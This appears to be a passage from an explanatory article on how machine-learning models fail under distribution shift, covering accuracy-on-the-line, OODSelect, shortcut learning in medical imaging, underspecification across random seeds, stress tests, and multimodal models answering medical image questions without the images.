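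The 48% and 16% come from two separate relabelling projects, which may have used different standards. In an earlier hand check of 1,000 images from each test, the figures were much closer together, at 34.4% and 30.0%. If those figures are more accurate, extra labels explain less of the drop. Anzaku and colleagues also found that some of the gap remained when they compared images with the same number of labels. The original drop of 11 to 14 points therefore overstates how much the models' ability fell, but by exactly how much is still uncertain.

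### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or collected more than 3,000 models of many designs. They compared each model's accuracy on data from its training source (in-distribution) with its accuracy on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution). When they plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line. The fit, measured by $R^2$, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training data.

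Recht and colleagues had already described a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If a model's chance of being right depends only on its skill minus the difficulty of the image, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

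where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The probit scale undoes $\Phi$, so accuracy on any test becomes a straight-line function of skill, and accuracy on one test becomes a straight-line function of accuracy on another. A harder test lowers every model's score and keeps the order. The explanation assumes that a more skilled model is more likely to be right on every single image.

Many researchers found the pattern reassuring. If it holds, an engineer can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be the best in a new setting too. The pattern also suggested that models seldom rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label only in the training data, because a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut would lose accuracy elsewhere. But engineers can't predict how much accuracy will drop in a new setting unless they know where the line lies, and to find that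 out they normally need labelled data from that setting.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate on hospitals in their training data scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the trend on Camelyon17 could even reverse. They kept most of each network fixed and retrained its last layer for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy on the familiar hospitals tended to rise while accuracy on the new one fell. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the networks retrained for ten passes, all on one graph. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, and argue that earlier studies missed them by comparing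 too narrow a range of models. In such cases, an engineer who chooses by the ordinary test score will miss the best model for the new setting.

Worst-group scores may not hold up in use either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes between training and use. Across five training runs, a model's worst-group accuracy on data like its training data did not reliably predict its worst-group accuracy after the link changed.

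Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, found individual images on which more accurate models did worse. One is a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also shows a football. Only the more accurate networks recognised the ball, which made them less likely to give the official label. Kaplun and colleagues also collected 1,000 images on which the usual trend was reversed, so that a 20-point gain in accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test went with a loss of nearly 20 points on these images.

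### OODSelect

A thousand chosen images could be an isolated case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for much larger sets with a method called OODSelect.

1. Train a large number of models of different designs on the original data, and measure each one's accuracy on a held-out test from the same source.
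2. Run every model on every labelled case from the new source, and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and look for the $S$ new cases on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on the original test.
4. Because there are far too many subsets to try, give each case $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually to minimise

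$$\text{corr}(\text{original accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on weighted cases}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The second term in the formula, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the total weight close to $S$. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

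The subset that covered the largest share of its dataset came from chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 on all the new X-rays but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of them. The −0.60 figure is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives −0.46 for the same number of images. The correlation was about zero with 60,000 images and often below −0.95 with 30,000 or fewer.

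In other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to about half of a set of online comments. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data.

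That is a stronger claim than the correlations support. A correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as another rises, not how far it falls. Suppose one model is 1 percentage point less accurate than another on the 55,000 X-rays but 10 points more accurate on the rest. It is still about 1.5 points more accurate overall, and a hospital might reasonably choose it. Images that nearly every model gets right also have little effect on the correlation, because they raise every model's accuracy by about the same amount. The search can include thousands of these images, so 55,000 is not the number of patients for whom better models do worse.

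### Does the search create the pattern?

Anyone who searches thousands of images for a negative correlation might find one by chance. In one of several checks, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 in random subsets of 55,000 X-rays, so using only part of the data does not by itself reverse the trend. But the objection is about a deliberate search, which this check doesn't test.

Testing on separate models is a better check. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to choose settings and 20% to measure the final correlations. The negative correlation was still present in the last group, where it should have disappeared if the search had merely exploited lucky and unlucky answers from the first. It was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the final measurement came from different design families, so the pattern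 is not just an accident of particular models.

The third check was whether OODSelect only finds hard images. For the 1,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong, the correlation was zero, as it would be if every model failed on all of them. For the 7,500 hardest it was −0.44, and for the 55,000 hardest it was 0.84. Difficulty alone can produce a mild reversal in small subsets, but not one as strong as OODSelect found.

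None of these checks rules out wrong labels. If an X-ray with a tumour is labelled "no finding", a model that would recognise the tumour 95% of the time is marked correct only 5% of the time, while one that would recognise it 70% of the time is marked correct 30% of the time. Better models therefore score worse on such images, and new models will repeat the pattern. The images need not be among the hardest, because weaker models often predict the wrong label. Kaplun and colleagues found that wrong or ambiguous labels explained some of their reversed images but not all. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that a search based on model errors easily picks up wrong labels. In one such selection from the new ImageNet test, 49% of models' errors were on images with wrong labels.

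Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The changes that make a model more accurate in-distribution can then make it worse on other data.

The checks also test new models on the same images. OODSelect picks images by how models perform on them, and gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset. There are some clues in the X-ray data, where the selected images differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often the images showed support devices or one category of lung-lining disease. The share labelled "no finding" was almost the same, at 39% against 38%, so the search did not simply pick images with one label.

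Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe the subsets in words, but judged the results unreliable. For example, a model described a subset of everyday photographs as "x-ray or radiographic". Testing on fresh images would require better descriptions.

Models that match images to text and had no special training on the task did not show the reversal. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against interpreting this as robustness, because both collections may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

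Even with these doubts, the result undermines the reassurance many researchers took from accuracy on the line. The skill-and-difficulty explanation holds only if better models do better on every image, and a high correlation over a whole dataset is no evidence that they do. A hospital choosing between models would be better off comparing them on its own labelled cases, separately for each important group.

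### Drift and monitoring without labels

A distribution shift can also develop slowly after a model is put into use, as equipment, treatments and patients change. Engineers call this drift. Recht and colleagues matched the upload dates of their photographs because some objects, such as cars and mobile phones, had changed noticeably within a decade.

Correct labels often arrive late or not at all, so engineers monitor what they can observe, such as the inputs and the share of cases the model assigns to each class. Monitoring these can show that something has changed, but not always what. Suppose the screening model used to flag 10% of the people screened and now flags 20%. The disease may have spread from 5% to about 19% of them, so that about three quarters of the flags are correct. Or the disease may still affect 5%, while a new scanner has raised the false-alarm rate among healthy people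 from 6.3% to 17%, so that only one flag in five is correct. Counting flags doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Monitoring may miss a concept shift entirely, because the inputs and the model's answers can stay the same while the correct answers change.

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on old data, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow a very similar line. Engineers can measure agreement without labels, so they can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. The estimate gets worse as the two lines diverge, which can happen if the models all learned the same mistake and agree on wrong answers.

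*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data. In one case, predicted accuracy had a strong negative correlation with true accuracy, so the models predicted to be more accurate tended to be less accurate. Even a good estimate covers only average accuracy, so it can miss a decline in a small group.

Monitoring therefore works best with a regular sample of correctly labelled cases. If a hospital checks 200 random cases a month and the model is right on 93%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 3.5 points, so a single month would reveal only a fairly large drop. The sample also has to include cases that the model did not flag, because hospitals naturally follow up the patients it did flag, which reveals false alarms but not missed cases.

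### A randomised trial of mammography

Breast screening has an advantage here because many missed cancers are found later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used these cancers to judge an AI system in ordinary use. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every X-ray. With AI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray and helped them look for cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara, version 1.7.0.

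Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (the specificity), so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI would raise this rate by 20% or more. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out an increase that large.

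ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval also allows an 18% increase, so the result does not establish a decrease. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but that AI reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers found may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. However, detection improved for invasive cancers and not for the earliest kind, which has not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

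The trial showed what happens when radiologists work with Transpara, including when one of them reads alone because of its score. A held-out test could only have measured how well the software scored stored X-rays. Because chance decided which women got AI, the two groups of women should differ only by chance, even in hidden subclasses that nobody listed. The women, scanners and radiologists were those of the screening programme itself, so the comparison needed no weights and no assumption about which kind of shift had occurred. The follow-up also found cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists had detected, which labels based on the original X-rays would not have included.

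The results are still averages for one version of one product in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues found that detection improved consistently across ages and levels of breast density. But the AI group had only about 420 cancers, so a type that makes up 2% of cancers would account for eight or nine of them, too few to show whether the software helps to find it.

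## Models that pass the same test for different reasons

The mammography trial tested software where radiologists would use it, but most models are tested only on held-out data. Two models can get the same score on such a test while relying on different features of the input. One network may detect pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs, and another from a marker in the corner of the image that shows which hospital took the X-ray. Both may do well as long as the test X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training X-rays.

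A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. A model can end up relying on one for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Either no model can get the best test score without the shortcut, or a model could, but nothing in the data or the training procedure ensures that training produces such a model.

### When the best score requires a shortcut

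Doctors sometimes draw around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how the ink affects a melanoma-detecting network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the network found 22 of the melanomas and raised false alarms on 17 of the benign moles. With ink, it found all 23 melanomas but raised 58 false alarms. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, it found all 23 with only 3 false alarms.

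The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the network's scores for both benign moles and melanomas and left most of the ranking intact. The false-alarm rate more than tripled because many more benign moles crossed the fixed alarm threshold.

Because the researchers photographed the same moles each time, differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. The reason the network reacted to ink is less certain. The study suggests that ink may have been more common around melanomas than around benign moles in the more than 120,000 photographs used to train the network.

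If so, a model trained for the best score would have to use the ink, much as the earlier network used chest drains. Suppose a mole's appearance alone gives a 30% chance of melanoma, and that among moles that look like this one, ink is six times as common around melanomas as around benign moles. If the mole has ink around it, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 6}{0.3 \times 6 + 0.7} = 72\%$$

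A model that ignores the ink will classify this mole as benign and will usually be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the doctor who drew the mark may have used information that isn't in the photograph. But in deployment, the network is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgment, so the photograph may not have a mark.

Hospitals can leave their own marks on X-rays. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its pneumonia labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as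 a possibility.

The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined test. If pneumonia was as common in the test X-rays as in the full collections, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUROC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

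A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

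On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, the pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.815. That is well below 0.931 but above the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai X-rays alone, so these figures don't show that recognising the hospital hurt performance elsewhere. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

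| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Each unequal set gave a higher score than the equal set on the ordinary test and a lower score in Indiana. The Indiana X-rays include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap, but the higher scores on the ordinary test clearly came from something that did not help in Indiana.

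A model used in only one hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine helps predict it. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

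The most famous story about a shortcut has no confirmed source. In the usual version, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces printed versions back to 1992. They differ on the country, the decade, the kind of photograph, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed.

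Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but their published work does not mention a network that had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled suggesting this explanation after a talk at about that time, and people may have repeated his comment until they took it for a finding. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, leaves out that the researchers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

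### Why training adopts shortcuts it does not need

An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel, but networks often also use the grass or sand behind it. Earlier explanations assumed that the real feature (here, shape) was sometimes uninformative or that the shortcut (the background) was easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that a classifier can rely on the shortcut even when neither is true. They studied simple classifiers that add up weighted features and are trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss.

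One cause is that gradient descent favours small weights. If it runs for long enough on such a classifier, it approaches the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that classifying more examples by shape takes larger weights, possibly because a larger collection includes more odd-looking animals. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, the classifier can use the background for most examples and shape only to correct the few cows on sand and camels on grass. This takes smaller weights overall than classifying every example by shape.

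They proved how strong this effect must be. Let the background be $+1$ or $-1$ and the margin 1. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify every animal by shape, and $\|w_{\text{few}}\|$ the size needed for the exceptions alone. The weight on the background is then at least

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{few}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}$$

If the exceptions need weights only 4% as large, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any cow that only just met the margin.

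The other cause is the early steps of training. At first every example has about the same loss, so each feature's weight grows in proportion to how well the feature matches the label on average. If the background matches 95% of the time, its average match is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 1 for shape, so the two weights grow almost equally fast. Later steps reduce the ratio of the background's weight to the shape's, but the steps get smaller as the loss falls. The ratio shrinks roughly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

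Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated this second cause in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added an artificial feature, such as a coloured line, that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. In a second version of the data, they repeated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repeating an image adds nothing new to classify, so the network doesn't need larger weights. The networks trained on the second version still relied more on the added feature. Nagarajan and colleagues' proofs cover only the simple classifiers, and they expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

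### When the data do not decide

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often don't have the same weakness, which suggests that a shortcut isn't always necessary for the best score. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with nearly equal test scores. These models may behave very differently on other data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. If $S$ of the $N$ people in the population are still susceptible, the number infected, $I$, changes at the rate

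$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the number of infections grows exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days.

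The size of the peak depends on the product $\beta D$ instead. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. Both versions would fit the early counts and pass a test on early days kept out of the fitting. In D'Amour and colleagues' own simulation, forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude, and the result depended on the starting guess for $D$. More early case counts would not have helped much. Forecasters need a different kind of evidence, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

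Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. They also repeated only the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images.

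They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, on the same images with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
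| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On ordinary images, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, no more variation than chance errors would produce. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than 20 times as large. If those accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on damaged ones, so an engineer who chose a copy by its ordinary score would in effect be choosing at random among copies that differ on damaged images.

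This is compatible with the accuracy-on-the-line pattern, which appears across models whose ordinary accuracies differ widely. The ordinary accuracies of these copies are too close to predict much about how they will differ on changed inputs. The seed also affects some properties more than others, as the small spread for changed brightness shows.

Copies of a network with similar average scores can make different mistakes. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers, on average, for 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Replacing one copy with another could therefore change many individual answers while leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

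Underspecification also affects much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Some groups of genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any variant in such a group with little effect on its accuracy in the population it was trained on. All 1,000 models did about equally well on new British participants, but their accuracy on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

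### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks one required behaviour that the ordinary test does not. D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds on medical and language models, again comparing copies that differed only in arbitrary details.

The simplest check is to divide the test cases into groups and score each one separately. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. The copies had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. Random groups of the same size would show as much variation as one darker type, with 798 images, only 3% of the time. For a lighter type, with 437 images, chance could easily explain the variation. The 3% result is only suggestive because the study examined several skin types.

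Engineers can also test a model under a chosen shift, such as new equipment. Researchers tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on those 287 images than on the 3,712 images in the ordinary test. Even allowing for the smaller number of images, chance would produce a difference this large only 0.7% of the time. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital could have approved either copy on the same evidence and got different results after buying the new camera.

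The third method uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, which either should not affect the answer or should affect it in a known way. D'Amour and colleagues applied it to a network that uses hospital records to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning, and extra ones at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. A network can therefore use the time of a test as a clue to how concerned the doctors are. To check for this, the researchers shifted the times in each patient's record, and in a second version also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

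The changes lowered the networks' scores and made the scores vary more. Two copies that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their warnings, mostly for different patients. Changing the time is an imperfect test because kidney function varies somewhat over the day. But a model trained without time information got the same score on the ordinary test, so the data did not require this shortcut, whereas they may have required the ink.

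Researchers can also test language models with matched pairs. BERT is a language model that engineers adapt to particular tasks with extra training. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of it that rated how similar two sentences were. Each version compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The team then measured how strongly each version's ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, but all the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, so a version could score well without strongly linking gender to occupation.

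### What a stress test can settle

A clear failure on a fair stress test shows that a model lacks a required behaviour, but a pass is much narrower evidence. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, results on one stress test were usually a poor guide to results on another, so a model that copes with spelling mistakes may still fail on negation. A result also applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model of the same design, so engineers who retrain the model, even on the same data, need to run the test again.

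Retraining with several seeds can help show why a model failed. If all the copies score the same on the ordinary test but only some repeat the failure, a model can fit the data without the shortcut. Engineers can then add a requirement, such as equal answers on matched pairs, possibly without losing any accuracy on the ordinary test. If every copy repeats the failure, the cause is less clear, because fitting the data may require the shortcut or gradient descent may always lead to it, as in the case of the cows and camels. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed reveals just part of the range of models a procedure could produce.

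Engineers who have several models with equal scores can average their predictions. This combination, called an ensemble, is useful for estimating uncertainty, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen model, because some of its members may have learned the wrong feature.

The main limit is that somebody has to think of a stress test before anyone can run it. One way around this is to make models reveal the alternatives. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for using the same features. For each training example, they calculate each model's input gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty is

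$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\ \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

It equals 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. A second penalty discourages the models from responding to changes that don't occur in natural images, since otherwise they could differ in ways that would never matter.

In a test with questions about photographs, the method produced three models that gave the same answers on most training and validation images but relied on different parts of them. The method can show that several solutions fit the data, but engineers can't use the ordinary score to choose among them. They still need examples from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features should matter.

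Other researchers search for associations that a model has already learned. Methods such as DOMINO need a defined task with correct answers. Nobody knows in advance all the biases a model contains, so *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a framework that works without such a task to find and name unexpected associations in models trained on images and text.

Testing on data from many new places can also expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. Zech and colleagues recommend this for X-ray models, and *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) notes that medical reporting guidelines have long included tests on outside data. The method works when the shortcut differs from place to place, as hospital markers do, but it can miss one that exists nearly everywhere, such as the chest drain.

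### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures from the web. They can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car", without any training for that task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models for shortcuts.

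The hardest test was UrbanCars, which asks whether a picture shows a city type of car, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations form eight groups, including city cars with a country background and object, and the reverse. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% correctly classified 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% of the pictures in their worst groups. Guessing would give 50%, so the first model did worse than chance in its worst group. The pictures are artificial, but an engineer who chose between these models by ImageNet score would not have seen the difference.

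Larger models were not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on its worst UrbanCars group. Despite that average drop, the UrbanCars results were almost evenly split, with the larger model doing better in 12 of 26 comparisons and worse in 13.

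The training data seem to matter more than size. Among models trained on roughly two billion captioned images, those trained on a carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the models also differed in design. In their more controlled comparisons, models trained on filtered and larger collections also did better.

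Because the 194 models differ in design and training data, this study can't show how much a change of seed alone would matter. The seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues date from 2020 and used much smaller models than today's leading ones, but they did include pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Five copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed varied by 3.35 points on a test of social stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard at the time. Everyone who adapts the same pretrained model starts with the effects of its one arbitrary seed.

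General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images can also do well for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six of them multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each with a short description of a patient and at least one medical image. They then asked the questions again without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

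| Questions | GPT-5, with image | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| NEJM, image required | 66.3% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 37.1% |

The JAMA result may reflect the questions more than the models. If the written description is enough for a diagnosis, answering from it is not an error. But GPT-5's score of 86.6% is then poor evidence that it can read medical images, since it scored almost as well without them.

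The 175 questions are harder to explain this way. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 37.7% of them correctly, with a confidence interval of about plus or minus 7 points, which is clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Gu and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised questions published online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so its advantage had depended on the original options. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, because the wrong options were easier to rule out.

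GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the same questions without images because it often refused to answer. A refusal would be more useful to a doctor who had forgotten to attach the image, but the test counted it as an error.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret these drops as reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. With only 40 questions, the interval around each score extends roughly 12 to 15 points either way. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better even under the stricter tests, so the exact figures don't apply to current models.

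Specialised medical models have shown a similar weakness. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) gives a model an image with one correct and one incorrect caption and asks it to choose. Four leading medical models did very well on ordinary questions about images but had trouble with this simpler task, which suggests that they may not have interpreted the images correctly. Testers can use this test, or remove the image, without guessing which shortcut a model has learned. They only need to know which part of the input the answer should depend on.

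## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut would do less harm if its confidence dropped on the cases it gets wrong. A hospital could act on the answers with 99% confidence and have a doctor check those with 60%. To do this safely, the hospital needs to know how often the answers with 99% confidence are right.

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence in that answer and $Y$ the correct label, calibration means that

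$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Of 100 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

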